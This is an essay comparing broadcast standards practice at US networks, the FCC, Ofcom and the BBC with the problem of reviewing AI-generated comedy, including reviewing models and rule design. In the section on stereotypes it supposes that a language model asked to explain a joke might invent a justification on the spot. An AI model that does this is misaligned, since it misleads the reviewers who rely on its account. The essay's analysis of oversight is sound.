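# What Broadcast Standards Departments Reveal About Governing Machine-Generated Comedy

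## Who decides what comedy may be broadcast, and what changes when machines write it

Broadcast standards are the rules that radio and television companies apply to their own programmes. They cover which words a performer may say, how to treat sex, cruelty or religion, and what children may see. A standards office within the broadcaster checks programmes against these rules. Most US networks call this office standards and practices, and the BBC calls it Editorial Policy. Broadcasters have been deciding which jokes to air for about a century. AI systems now write and perform comedy too, some of them around the clock, and it is unclear how much of the broadcasters' practice would work on their output.

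### The standards office, the regulators and the BBC

American writers and performers often call the standards office "the network censors", but it is a private department on the network's payroll. *Standards and Practices*, from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, traces the work back to 1921, when engineers had orders to use an emergency switch if someone at the microphone strayed onto an unsuitable subject. The office works mainly by pre-review, or checking material before it airs. It can ask for a cut or a rewrite, or keep an item off the air, and it needs no special law for this because a publisher may always decline to publish. By the museum's account, its main purpose has always been to hold together an audience the network can sell to advertisers, and protecting the company's good name comes second. The office also acts for the local stations that carry the network's programmes,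 because they hold the licences.

The licences come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator. Section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 denies it the power of censorship. *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes the Supreme Court's explanation that the section has historically barred the FCC from scrutinising a programme before its release, but that the FCC may review what a station has already aired. It can fine a station, revoke its licence, or count a violation against it at renewal. Stations may not air obscene material at any hour, or indecent material between 6am and 10pm. The Court gave its explanation of section 326 in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), after a radio station played a monologue full of strong language by the comedian George Carlin in the afternoon.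 *Television Censorship* (Hall, 2022) recounts that the Court upheld the FCC's power to punish the station, largely because young children might have been listening.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also waits until after broadcast to act. In *A programme that is yet to be broadcast on TV or radio* (2020), Ofcom states that it is not a censor, that it has no power to approve programmes in advance, and that viewers worried about a forthcoming show should contact the broadcaster. Section 319 of the *Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom to write a code and keep it under review. The code must apply "generally accepted standards", the UK's legal test of what audiences at large would find acceptable, so as to protect the public adequately from offensive and harmful material. These standards change over time. Ofcom's code bans no type of language outright, but it is strict about the hours before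 the 9pm watershed, when television must suit an audience that includes children. If viewers complain, Ofcom decides whether to investigate, and an investigation may end in a breach, a formal finding that the programme broke the rules.

The BBC has its own standards office, and Ofcom also regulates it. The BBC's board must set, publish, review and observe its rulebook, the Editorial Guidelines. The trade paper Broadcast, in *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, reported that the current edition would replace the 2019 one on 1 September 2025. Lawyers and the guidelines provide advice, but editorial managers make the final decision to broadcast. They refer a risky item to a named senior person, who must approve it before release. Anyone who wants to depart from the guidelines needs a very strong reason and a divisional director's agreement, and must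 consult the director of Editorial Policy and Standards. The consultation draft of the 2025 edition applied these standards to everything the BBC puts out, "whoever creates it", which is broad enough to include a machine-written script. Since a December 2025 update to the BBC's agreement with the government, Ofcom has also drawn up a code for the BBC's online output, the *BBC Online Material Code*.

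So neither regulator reads a script before it airs. That review is left entirely to the company that hopes to profit from the programme or win an audience with it, and if the company has no standards office, nobody does it. Hall judges that networks and advertisers have restricted television far more than Western governments have.

### How the rulebooks came about

By 1934 NBC had a detailed code for programmes and advertising and the means to apply it, according to *They Keep the Standards High*, a 1950s article in Radio Age, the house magazine of NBC's parent company, RCA. *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (MacCarthy, 1995) dates the first code of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade body, to January 1928. That code had no means of enforcement, and stations largely ignored its successor of 1929. The 1939 code had a committee to enforce it, and within about a year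 it had helped to push the radio preacher Father Coughlin off the air. Broadcasters had reason to be firmer because the FCC's chairman had warned them in late 1938, during the uproar over Orson Welles's radio drama *The War of the Worlds*, that if they did not police themselves, others would.

The same fear produced the television code. In May 1951 Senator William Benton introduced a bill for a citizens' board that would report to Congress on programmes every year, and in July an NAB committee began drafting the code. The Museum of Broadcast Communications dates the code's adoption to 1950, which cannot be right if drafting started in 1951. MacCarthy says the industry adopted it at the end of 1951, with effect from March 1952. *The Television Code* (1952), published by the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, as the NAB was then called, supports his dates. Its second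 printing, from January 1952, carries the line "Effective March 1, 1952".

Stations that subscribed to the NAB's code could display a Seal of Good Practice, which the NAB could take away for gross or continuing violations. More than 67 percent of stations subscribed. Among other things, the code forbade them to show racial or national types in a way that ridiculed the race or nationality. In 1969 Senator John Pastore wanted the NAB to go further and clear the networks' entertainment programmes. NBC and ABC agreed, but CBS refused, arguing that no one body should have the last word on what the networks aired.

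Two court cases led to the end of the code. In 1975, after pressure from the FCC's chairman, the NAB adopted a "family viewing" rule that kept unsuitable entertainment out of the early evening. Television writers sued, and in November 1976 a federal judge held that the FCC had improperly pressed the industry into the policy, and barred the NAB from enforcing it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1979, but that year the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the code's limits on advertising. The NAB settled in November 1982 and soon abandoned the whole code, including its rules on taste. Responsibility for standards then fell entirely to the networks' own standards offices.

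An antitrust dispute over the number of commercials ended the broadcasting industry's rules on taste. The judge gave weight to the code's real penalties, since a suspended station stood to lose advertising. AI companies that wanted a shared comedy code with penalties might run into the same law, although MacCarthy points out that the ruling did not make every enforceable code illegal. Congress showed a way around the problem in 1990, when it gave broadcasters a three-year antitrust exemption so that they could agree on standards for violence.

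Britain relied on statute. Hall notes that the Television Act of 1954 banned programmes that offended good taste. By 2003 Parliament was using the test of generally accepted standards. Section 319 lists what Ofcom must consider when it sets those standards, including the likely degree of harm or offence, the size and make-up of the audience, what that audience expects, the chance that someone will come across the material unawares, and the desirability of keeping editorial control independent. Much of this amounts to context, meaning the circumstances, such as programme, time, likely audience and warnings, that make the same material acceptable in one place and not in another.

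### Why jokes are hard to regulate

Context matters for all programmes, but especially for comedy. A joke typically sets up an expectation and then breaks it (philosophers call this the incongruity theory of humour), and the easiest expectations to break are often the ones about decent behaviour that broadcasting rules are meant to protect. A rule against breaking them would remove a good deal of comedy along with the offence.

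The meaning of a joke also depends on more than its words. *Radio Age* asked whether a comedian could play George Washington for a laugh, since a performer could play him without offending anyone. The costume and even the lines might be identical. The target of the joke matters just as much. In *All in the Family*, the CBS sitcom of the 1970s, the main character regularly made bigoted remarks, and the audience was meant to laugh at him for making them. A reviewer who saw only one of those lines on a page might reasonably read it as the ridicule that the 1952 code prohibited.

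The limits on broadcast comedy also depend on which viewers the networks want to reach. The Television Academy's *Censorship* connects the success of *All in the Family* with a change in how networks measured their audience. In the 1950s and 1960s, they treated viewers as a single mass and assumed that they had the values of the white middle-class family, which is why the married couple in *The Dick Van Dyke Show* slept in twin beds. Once ratings researchers could separate viewers by age, education and income, the networks sought younger and better-off ones, and subjects that had been off limits began to appear regularly.

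Standards offices have never tried to prevent all offence. Stockton Helffrich, who ran NBC's office, told *Radio Age* that his staff helped producers say what they wanted in a manner "acceptable to the widest possible majority". Any judgement of what a majority will accept applies to a particular public at a particular time, and it goes out of date.

### Three forms of machine-made comedy

Using AI to produce a comedy does not by itself create a new problem for a standards office. Andrew Dickinson, a human writer, wrote *No Big Deal*, a sitcom about venture capitalists that premiered on YouTube in September 2026, and an AI studio produced it. Perspective Media reports in *Sitcom produced entirely by AI is released on YouTube* (2026) that he turned to AI because a conventional pilot would have been slow and too expensive. A standards office could review the show like any other pilot, by reading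 the script, watching the episode and asking for changes. Review becomes difficult when the generator (the AI system that writes or performs the comedy) produces material faster than anyone can watch it, or makes it for someone no reviewer knows anything about.

A continuous stream is the form closest to television. Botflix, on its site *AI TV*, advertises a free network of four live channels that run 24 hours a day, with AI-generated robot sitcoms, news, music videos and ads. The AI sitcom "Nothing, Forever" was an earlier stream. If a continuous channel consists of finished clips, reviewing them before broadcast is laborious but possible. Improvisation is much harder to review, because the material doesn't exist until the audience is already watching. In September 2026 the streamer N3on announced an endless AI version of himself on the site Kick, and asked viewers not to make him do anything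 that could land him in jail. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that he responded to the backlash by saying it was not AI. AI streamers do exist, though, such as Neuro-sama, an AI character active since December 2022.

Other comedy has an audience of one, as when someone asks a chatbot for a limerick about their boss and perhaps nobody else ever reads it. Video may also be made for individual viewers. *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a Google concept, not yet a service, for a round-the-clock channel whose programmes and advertisements adapt to whoever is watching, with the viewer as a central figure in the stories. A test based on what audiences at large would accept is hard to apply when each viewer sees a different programme.

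Finally, some accounts post in bulk. *Instagram is flooded with AI-generated slop of foot-obsessed 'Conan'* (Sarlin, 2026) describes clips in which a fake Conan O'Brien, whose real late-night show ended five years ago, interviews fake guests, such as "Angela", a flight attendant who implores him to keep his eyes on hers. CNN says that these highly sexualised clips of famous late-night hosts are drawing millions of views. *At last! Instagram cracks down on the AI joke thieves* (Richardson, 2026) reports that other accounts have AI avatars perform jokes taken from working comedians. A reviewer could easily judge any one of these clips, because each is short and finished, but there are a great many and no broadcaster is responsible for them. Section 319 covers television and radio services, and the FCC's programme rules apply to broadcasters, so any check before posting is up to the platform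 or the account holder.

### Four questions for every mechanism

Standards offices grew up around a schedule with a fixed number of hours in it, and around writers whom a reviewer could telephone. Whether any of their methods would carry over to a generator depends on four things:

1. Can it keep pace with the output?
2. Does it have the information it needs?
3. Is someone answerable for the result?
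4. Does it learn from its errors?

Broadcasting's record suggests that human reviewers would struggle to keep pace with a generator. A traditional US network had at least 80 people in its standards department by 1985, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, and the networks later stopped reviewing every episode of established series. The obvious remedy is a reviewing model, a separate AI system or classifier that scores the generator's output for offensive or harmful content. It would probably be fast enough, but it might lack context. A network's reviewer knew the programme, the time slot and the performer before opening the script, while a reviewing model may receive only a line of text.

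Broadcasting's greatest strength is accountability, because someone identifiable is always responsible. A US station can lose its licence, and the BBC's Director-General, as editor-in-chief, is ultimately responsible for everything it publishes. Responsibility was less clear for N3on's stream, which ran on Kick and used his own face. His announcement credited an OpenAI model and an AI video company. When people objected, he said he had been presented with the opportunity and thought "they" were working on fixing a few things.

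Learning from review errors is difficult because one of the two kinds is hard to detect. Viewers will report unacceptable material that review lets through (a miss), but they cannot complain about acceptable material that it stops (a false alarm), because they never see it. In television, the writers complained instead. According to the museum's account, by far the most frequent complaints about standards offices came from the creative side, which thought them too accommodating to the most conservative viewers. When a machine generates the jokes, no writer objects to the cuts, so the reviewing model could stop good jokes for years without anyone knowing unless someone deliberately samples what it blocks.

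## Writing the rules: fixed bans and matters of judgement

A rule about jokes can ban particular subjects and words, or it can set a general standard that someone applies to each joke. Road law uses both kinds of rule. Anyone can use a speedometer to check whether a car is over the speed limit, but a court has to decide whether someone drove carelessly. The BBC has used both kinds for comedy, in a pamphlet from the late 1940s and in its 2025 guidelines.

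### The Green Book

The pamphlet was the *BBC Variety Programmes Policy Guide For Writers and Producers*. The Independent's *The BBC's prim and proper guide to jokes sparing blushes* dates it to 1948. British Comedy Guide's *Sounds Familiar* dates it to 1949 and says people called it the Green Book because of its khaki covers.

The web page *BBC Green Book* reproduces the BBC's rules. They placed an absolute ban on jokes about lavatories, effeminacy in men and "immorality of any kind", and on suggestive references to honeymoon couples, chambermaids, fig leaves, lodgers and the habits of rabbits, among other things. Producers had to delete "damn", "blast" and "ruddy" from light entertainment scripts. Performers could not impersonate Winston Churchill, and needed Vera Lynn's permission to impersonate her. Nobody could joke about the name of the MacGillicuddy of the Reeks, an Irish clan chief.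 The BBC also barred jokes about any physical infirmity, disease, war injury or "mental deficiency", because such jokes could cause great distress to invalids and their relatives.

Such a list makes decisions predictable. A writer could tell before starting that a joke about stammering would not get on air, and two producers with different tastes would give the same answer. This mattered because the BBC had no official censors in normal times and left producers to enforce most of the policy themselves.

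Even so, producers needed judgement to apply the list. One of the forbidden jokes about ladies' underwear was "winter draws on". A producer who failed to hear "drawers" in it would have passed it as a remark about the weather, and the BBC couldn't list every such pun. It also turned down cleaned-up versions of well-known vulgar jokes, on the grounds that they were funny only to people who knew the originals. Many writers of the day, some fresh from army barracks, enjoyed sneaking double meanings past the BBC. A word-matching filter would have the same trouble with a generator, which has probably learned many old innuendos from its training data.

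The list also reflected its writers' blind spots. They banned jokes about underwear, but The Independent found that they expressly permitted a racial slur in the name for minstrel acts. Their ban on jokes about infirmity was too broad, covering a blind comedian's stories about his own blindness as well as cruel remarks about blind people. Producers who followed the list most carefully would have made the most mistakes of both kinds.

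The BBC left political jokes mostly to producers' judgement. It told them that it could give no precise general directive, because the performer, the delivery and the context all mattered. Comedians could "take a crack at the Government of the day" and at the Opposition, provided they did it "sensibly, without undue acidity, and above all funnily". The BBC also set a few fixed bans on political material, such as one on personal abuse of ministers.

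If a producer was unsure about a joke and had nobody senior to ask, the BBC's advice was "When in doubt, take it out". A generator can easily follow this advice because it can replace a deleted joke in a second, while a human writer may have spent the afternoon on it. But doubtful jokes are often the surprising ones, so over thousands of jokes, a generator that always dropped them would probably produce inoffensive comedy that nobody much enjoyed.

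### The 2025 standard

Under the *Harm and Offence* chapter of the BBC's 2025 guidelines, potentially offensive material must have a clear editorial purpose and a context that justifies it. Producers have to consider what the programme's own audience expects and the generally accepted standards of audiences at large, so a show could please everyone who watches it and still fall short. In an earlier edition of the chapter, the BBC described applying those standards as "a matter of judgement".

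Some fixed bans remain. BBC programmes for pre-school children may not contain any offensive language, and nobody may use the three swear words the BBC classes as the strongest language on television before the watershed. After the watershed, a producer who wants to use one of those words needs approval from the head of the channel, who applies the standard to decide whether the joke goes out.

The BBC has also changed its advice on doubtful material. It now describes creative risk-taking as a vital part of its mission, and asks for more thought, care and planning as the risk of offence rises. This is a much better rule for comedy, but applying it takes people's time, and a generator could produce enough material to use up any amount of it.

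A writer working under a standard can predict what questions will be asked about a joke, but not always how they will be answered. In a *Little Britain* sketch first shown in 2003, for example, a character played by David Walliams describes an Asian character in racist terms. The BBC's *Little Britain sketch racist and outdated, Ofcom audience research says* reports that participants in Ofcom's research felt "society had moved on". The BBC replied that it judges all its jokes "on context and intent", and that the sketches were meant to ridicule the prejudice. The participants were considering what people would now accept, while the BBC was considering what the writers had intended. Both considerations belong in the standard, so it could not settle the argument by itself.

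The 2025 guidelines do set a test for using the strongest racist and discriminatory words. Programme-makers need a specific reason to use the word, beyond wanting to expose or condemn discrimination. For instance, the audience might not understand the point without it. The BBC accepts that such a reason may exist in comedy, among other areas.

### Stereotypes and real people

Comedy relies heavily on stereotypes, and the BBC used to be stricter about them. In an older set of producers' guidelines, it told staff that "stereotypes should be avoided" when portraying social groups. Under paragraph 5.4.51 of the 2025 guidelines, a programme may include a stereotype "exaggerated for comic or dramatic effect" if the audience would expect it. In the same paragraph, the BBC warns that audiences may find "casual or purposeless" stereotypes offensive.

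So the exaggeration has to serve a purpose. A sitcom about a snobbish family can make the snobbery enormous, because that is what the show is about. If a foreign waiter with a funny accent appears for ten seconds and leaves, it is hard to say what the accent was for. This distinction is hard to apply to machine-generated comedy. Stereotypes are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model prompted for a quick comic waiter may well produce a stock one for no particular reason. A reviewer can ask a human writer what the accent is for, but a model's answer to the same question might be a justification made up on the spot.

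Jokes about real people come under paragraph 5.4.44. The rule dates from the 2010 guidelines, two years after the radio broadcast in which Russell Brand and Jonathan Ross left lewd phone messages for the actor Andrew Sachs. Under the 2010 clause, remarks about real people were to be "proportionate to their target". The 2025 version allows programmes to include intimidating, humiliating or aggressive behaviour, as long as the audience would expect it and it is not "disproportionate when aimed at real people".

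The older wording was more useful in one respect, because it made clear that a joke should be measured against its target. A minister who has just embarrassed himself in public can take a harsher joke than a passer-by. The 2025 wording keeps the idea of proportion but leaves out the target. Most producers will presumably still consider the target, since it is hard to see what else a remark could be out of proportion to, but a reviewing model that applied the wording literally might not. The reference to audience expectations doesn't help much either, because the audience for a roast expects cruelty whoever the target is.

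Before anyone can apply the rule, they have to know that the person is real. The Green Book warned producers not to give a bad character the name of a living person in similar circumstances, and told them to look up titled people in reference books. It admitted that no safeguard was complete. A generator that invents hundreds of dentists, landlords and councillors will sometimes use the name of a real one. Software could quickly check the names against public records, though common names would cause many false alarms.

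### How Ofcom ranks offensive words

Regulators who base a standard on what the public accepts need a way to find out what that is. In Britain, the polling company Ipsos asks people on Ofcom's behalf. Ofcom's latest study, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), follows earlier ones in 2010, 2016 and 2021.

For this edition Ipsos surveyed 4,289 UK adults online in March 2026, with quotas to make the sample nationally representative. At least 1,000 people assessed each of the 183 words and phrases, giving their spontaneous view of how acceptable it would be on television before and after the watershed. Between April and June, Ipsos also ran 24 online focus groups and 10 long interviews to find out why people answered as they did. Ofcom then published a quick reference guide that, for the first time, rates each term separately for before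 and after the watershed.

The survey is larger than the 2021 edition, for which Ipsos asked 368 people about all 186 words (*Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*). If both samples were random, the margin of error on each word would have fallen from about five percentage points to about three. But the 2021 edition included 37 discussion groups and 25 interviews (Antoniou, 2021, *Ofcom publishes its research on offensive language on TV and radio*). The 2026 research is therefore probably better at ranking the words, but draws on fewer discussions of the reasons for those rankings.

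People in the 2026 research found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language because swearing does not target a group. They thought society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory words. They found terms about race, nationality and ethnicity among the least acceptable, and thought some of them harmful at any hour. They also considered language about mental and physical health conditions particularly sensitive. The Green Book banned "damn" and permitted a racial slur, which is close to the reverse of these priorities.

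*Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* describes a similar survey that New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) runs. In late 2025, the survey found that tolerance of strong language had dipped since 2021, after rising for a long period. A model with an outdated sense of what is rude could therefore be too lenient as well as too strict.

The BBC uses Ofcom's research directly in its rules. The divisional director, or a named delegate, must approve any use of the strongest racist language, which the BBC defines as the words in Ofcom's "strong" column. This lets the BBC leave the job of keeping the list current to people who survey the public, but the reference itself needs updating. The footnote in the 2025 guidelines cites Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), which the 2026 edition has replaced. Each word now has separate ratings for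 before and after the watershed, and the BBC does not make clear which one counts.

In its *Note to Broadcasters Offensive Language Breaches* (2022), Ofcom explained that it had judged seven cases by its 2016 research because that was the current edition when the programmes went out. An AI company that updated its word ratings every week would need to record which version it had used for each joke, so that people could later tell whether the reviewing model had made a mistake or the ratings had changed.

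The ranking still covers only part of what makes a joke offensive. Ofcom's participants considered what was broadcast, how it was broadcast, who was saying it and why, and a table of words helps mainly with the first.

### What AI developers publish

The best-known rulebook for an AI model is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also removed most of its detailed style rules (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

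None of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec is specifically about humour, so they apply to an offensive joke much as they would to anything else a model writes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the parts that would probably matter most. To minimise harm, a model should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Care includes paying attention to the people affected and following "relevant social and professional norms". A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what someone wants.

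This is a standard with a few fixed limits, so it is much closer to the BBC's 2025 guidelines than to the Green Book. "Relevant social norms" plays roughly the same role as generally accepted standards in Britain. A British producer can check Ofcom's research to see what the public accepts, but it is harder to say what a model should rely on, particularly when the user's country may be unknown. Both organisations also want to protect their reputations. The BBC warns that material beyond generally accepted standards may damage its reputation, and an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

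Anthropic, the developer of Claude, guides its models with a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this constitution with OpenAI's Model Spec and reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. When the BBC changes a rule, it can expect its producers to follow it from a set date, even if some slip up, whereas OpenAI has to train the new rule into a model and is still looking for methods that do this well.

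A standard needs good examples, because readers learn from them how to apply it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. This would be a serious weakness in a standard for comedy, where the difficult cases are the ones that cause problems. The BBC's paragraph on stereotypes is no better, since it contains no examples, but BBC producers can telephone Editorial Policy for advice.

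The Spec also leaves room for someone else to write the comedy rules. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A company that runs an AI comedy channel is one of these developers, in a position rather like that of a broadcaster under Ofcom's code. It would be unwise for the company to use the Spec in place of a standards department. The company knows what the channel is for and who watches it, so it, rather than OpenAI, can write down what a joke on the channel may do.

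### One rule written both ways

If the company wanted a rule on jokes about disability, it might write a ban in the style of the Green Book: "Do not make jokes about any physical or mental disability."

A standard that borrows from the BBC's 2010 and 2025 rules might read: "You may joke about disability if our audience would expect it and the disability has a purpose in the joke beyond being laughed at. A joke aimed at a real person must be proportionate to its target."

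Here are three jokes to try them on:

1. A comedian who uses a wheelchair describes a restaurant whose accessible entrance is at the top of three steps.
2. A sitcom gives a minor character a heavy stammer, and there is nothing else to the character.
3. A topical show makes fun of the way a named town councillor walks. The councillor walks like that because of an illness, but the script doesn't mention it.

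The ban wrongly blocks the restaurant joke. The joke mocks the restaurant, which few people would want to protect, and it easily passes under the standard.

Both rules stop the stammering character. The Green Book described stammering as the most common subject for gags of this kind, and it is a fair example of what the BBC now calls a purposeless stereotype. Under the standard, however, the writer could make the butt of the joke a customer too impatient to let the man finish his sentence, and a reviewer might well accept the scene. Two reviewers might also disagree, which would not happen under the ban.

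The joke about the councillor is the hardest to catch. The ban covers it, but a filter that enforces the ban by searching for words about disability would miss it because it contains none. The standard should stop it too, because the illness has nothing to do with the councillor's work and a town councillor is a small target. But a reviewing model given only the script would probably classify it as ordinary political mockery and pass it.

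The company could use a list to pick out jokes for closer review and the standard to judge them, as the BBC does with its strongest language. That would save the restaurant joke and give the sitcom writer a chance to fix the scene. It would not catch the joke about the councillor unless someone, or some other system, had information about the illness.

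## Reviewing scripts before broadcast and referring the risky ones

US networks checked a comedy several times before it aired, from the script to the recording. The BBC left most of the checking to the people who made the programme, but required them to refer the riskiest material to a named manager. In October 2008 BBC Radio 2 had three days to check a recorded comedy show but still broadcast material that led two of its senior managers to resign.

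### From draft to final clearance

Writers have described the network process in enough detail to follow a joke through it, although their stories come from different shows and decades.

A reviewer usually first reads a joke in a draft script. Pomerantz (2009), in *A Joke Is Just A Joke?*, remembers one he wrote for *Lateline*, an NBC sitcom that starred Al Franken as a guileless television reporter. The reporter promotes a fundraiser for the burns unit of a Jewish children's hospital and cheerfully adds that you don't have to be Jewish, "Just burnt." The day after the writers handed in the script, the NBC censor phoned to say that they couldn't joke about burnt children. Franken told the censor that it was a great joke. When that failed, he phoned the president of NBC and, between bouts of screaming, explained that the character would never mock the children and was just pleased that the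 unit took everybody. A reviewer who had only the script could easily have missed the character's good intentions.

The cast then reads the script aloud to people from the network and the studio at a table reading. The sitcom writer Rob Long (2007) described the next steps in *Standards and Practices*, a commentary for the radio station KCRW. On the way out, someone from the standards office points to a joke and says they will have to talk about it. The joke stays in for a rewrite or two. Then, before the episode is shot, a fax arrives with a list of things to delete. The writers can complain to the executive assigned to their show or to the network president, and they sometimes win. Otherwise, they think of another joke.

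Comedians on talk shows went through their acts in rehearsal. When Lenny Bruce appeared on Steve Allen's programme in April 1959, he told the audience he had promised "Continuity" he would behave and do all the lines they had rehearsed, according to *Censor-y Overload* (van Miltenburg, 2020), a history thesis on 1960s sketch comedy. Continuity Acceptance was NBC's name for its standards office. A rehearsal shows a reviewer the tone and gestures that a script leaves out.

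Reviewers check a sketch again once it has been recorded. In 2016 Fox's standards office told the makers of the sketch show *Party Over Here* not to shoot a sketch about a woman who gets rid of ghosts by having sex with them, but they shot it anyway. In Uproxx's *Paul Scheer Tells Us About His Fight With Network Censors*, Scheer, one of the producers, says it took six to seven hours of phone calls to reach the version Fox broadcast. The reviewers objected to a blurred ghost who was never there, and to the line "I come", by which the character meant she arrives at people's houses.

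The network can still cut material after the taping, but a cut causes the most trouble at that stage. In February 1960 Jack Paar, the host of NBC's *Tonight Show*, recorded a story about a woman who thinks "W.C." stands for water closet when the man she is dealing with means Wayside Chapel. NBC replaced the story with a news bulletin. Nobody told Paar, who found out by watching the show that evening. The following night he complained to the audience for eleven minutes and walked off. NBC broadcast the walkout with a voice-over defending its decision, and Paar stayed away until March. Had someone raised the story with him before the taping, he might have argued, but the dispute would probably not have been national news for a month.

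### Notes, bargains and difficult writers

Stockton Helffrich, who ran NBC's standards office in the 1950s, preferred repairing material to cutting it. In a magazine profile reprinted in Radio Age (Gross, 1957), he said he liked "This is how you can do it" better than a flat refusal. For the dance of the seven veils in NBC's production of Richard Strauss's opera *Salome*, he told the producers to put the performer in a flesh-coloured leotard and point the camera at her neck first. Once viewers knew that she had something on under the veils, the producers could "go to town". He used the same approach with Elvis Presley, whose dancing on another NBC show had outraged parents. Presley could appear with Steve Allen as long as the cameras showed less of his hips.

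Advice like this helps a producer see where the limit is and stay within it, but Helffrich did not always offer it. According to Gross, comedians were his "biggest problem children". He deleted a famous comedian's entire sketch about a lecherous Santa Claus who climbed down only the chimneys of attractive young women, because he would not let anyone damage children's belief in Santa.

Fox's reviewers gave Scheer no advice. When he asked what to change, they told him, "We can't tell you that. We just have to see it." He also never learned who made the decisions. The reviewers may have withheld advice because anyone who writes the fix shares the blame if it goes wrong, and because some jokes depend on how they are performed. But this left the writers to find the limit by trial and error. They learned, for instance, that a performer could tell audience members she wanted to "bone" or "hump"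 them, but could not say the stronger word even if it was bleeped.

The reviewer and the writer also bargain. Long says that a script often contains a second joke, further over the line than the one in the fax, that the reviewer has missed or not understood. The writers quietly give up the first joke so that nobody looks too closely at the second. A writer who has noticed this may well add something outrageous just to have something to give up.

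Some writers get their jokes through by being hard to deal with. Friends of Long's once cut a joke as requested, then saw a much more explicit one on the show that aired before theirs on the same network. They rang the standards office to ask why. By Long's account, the other show's writer was so rude that nobody wanted to phone him, so everything he wrote stayed in. Long is a comedian and may have embellished the story, but Franken's call to the president of NBC suggests that shouting was a recognised way to get material approved. If it worked, some of the difference between what two shows could broadcast came from their writers' tempers rather than their audiences.

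*Regulating Swish* (McCracken, 2013) examines how NBC's office handled programmes and advertisements from 1947 to 1952, at the start of television. It pays particular attention to "swish" routines, in which comedians put on stereotyped gay mannerisms. NBC and the broadcasters' trade body both had written codes, but McCracken concluded that the process was more "constant negotiation" than enforcement of fixed rules.

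### How many people it took

In the early 1950s NBC had 14 reviewers in New York and other groups in Washington, Chicago, Hollywood, Cleveland and San Francisco, according to Radio Age. Gross put Helffrich's staff at 35 in 1957, many of them outside New York. They checked every script, commercial and old Hollywood film, as well as popular songs and Shakespeare. The two figures don't show that the office grew, because the first covers only New York and the second covers the whole country.

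By 1985, a traditional network had 80 or more people reviewing programs and commercials, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications. They reviewed each episode of every series twice, once as a script and once at the recording, and screened more than 50,000 commercials a year. Networks later stopped reviewing every episode of established series, a change the museum connects with new owners, competition from cable channels and a government less inclined to regulate.

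Checking an established series less often is a sensible way to save time. After a season or two, the reviewers know the characters, and the writers know what the reviewers will say. A new series has no such history, so it needs most of the attention.

The number of lines that reviewers deleted is a poor measure of how much they controlled. Buck Henry, who wrote for *That Was the Week That Was*, NBC's satirical show of 1964, remembered lawyers being in the writers' room "all the time", yet he could recall only one joke that the show cut, about a famous racehorse whose owners might have sued. But van Miltenburg points out that NBC moved the show from Friday to Tuesday, which was awkward for a programme about the week's news, and took it off the air during both party conventions. Advertisers also sent people to watch rehearsals. They had no right to censor anything, but their presence may have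 made the writers more cautious. Comedians cut their own material too. One critic wrote that the satirist Mort Sahl seemed to be working under "velvet censorship" when he appeared on another show.

### The Smothers Brothers and CBS

Tom and Dick Smothers, who were folk-singing comedians, began *The Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour* on CBS in 1967. They got on with the network at first and described it as "very lenient" about their gentler satire. But CBS kept the singer Pete Seeger and Senator Everett Dirksen off the show because it considered them too political. The brothers also wanted to book Sahl but knew the network would not accept him.

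The brothers first fought the censors directly over the ninth show. Elaine May had written a three-part sketch in which she and Tom Smothers would play film censors, and CBS rejected it for "bad taste". The following week, *The New York Times* printed the first part beside an interview with the brothers, and the two pieces filled most of a page of the Sunday paper. CBS had kept the sketch off television, but it had also given the brothers a good story about a network that would not tolerate a joke about censorship.

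The disputes continued until 1969, when CBS cancelled the show in the middle of its third season and claimed a breach of contract. Van Miltenburg reports that the brothers and their writers now believe the network was looking for any excuse to cancel it because the new president, Richard Nixon, wanted it gone. Neither side was neutral. In Television Quarterly (1969), Richard Jencks of CBS retold Abraham Lincoln's story about a man whose horse catches its hoof in the stirrup. The man tells the horse that if it is getting on, he is getting off. Jencks thanked the public for supporting CBS's "decision to dismount".

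His joke describes the problem well, at least from the network's side. Helffrich could settle an argument about Presley by changing the camera angle because NBC and Allen both wanted Presley on the show. But by 1969 CBS and the brothers disagreed about who should decide what the programme was for, and they couldn't settle that by rewriting a sketch.

### Referral at the BBC

BBC comedy producers had their own fights with management. *Taboo Comedy*, a scholarly book on television humour, describes an internal "war against smut" that ran from the BBC's foundation in 1922 until 1960, when a new Director-General took over. Today some referrals are mandatory, and the approver depends on the material:

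| Material | Who must agree to it |
|---|---|
| The three strongest swear words, after the watershed | The head of the channel |
| The strongest racist language | The divisional director or a named delegate |
| Anything that departs from the Editorial Guidelines | The divisional director, and the programme-makers must also consult the director of Editorial Policy and Standards |

Riskier scripts need approval from more senior managers, partly because those managers have little time. A divisional director could not read every script but can consider a few difficult ones properly. The director is also further from the programme. The producer has worked with the comedian for months and wants the recording to go well, while the director has other programmes to protect and will have to explain the decision if it goes wrong.

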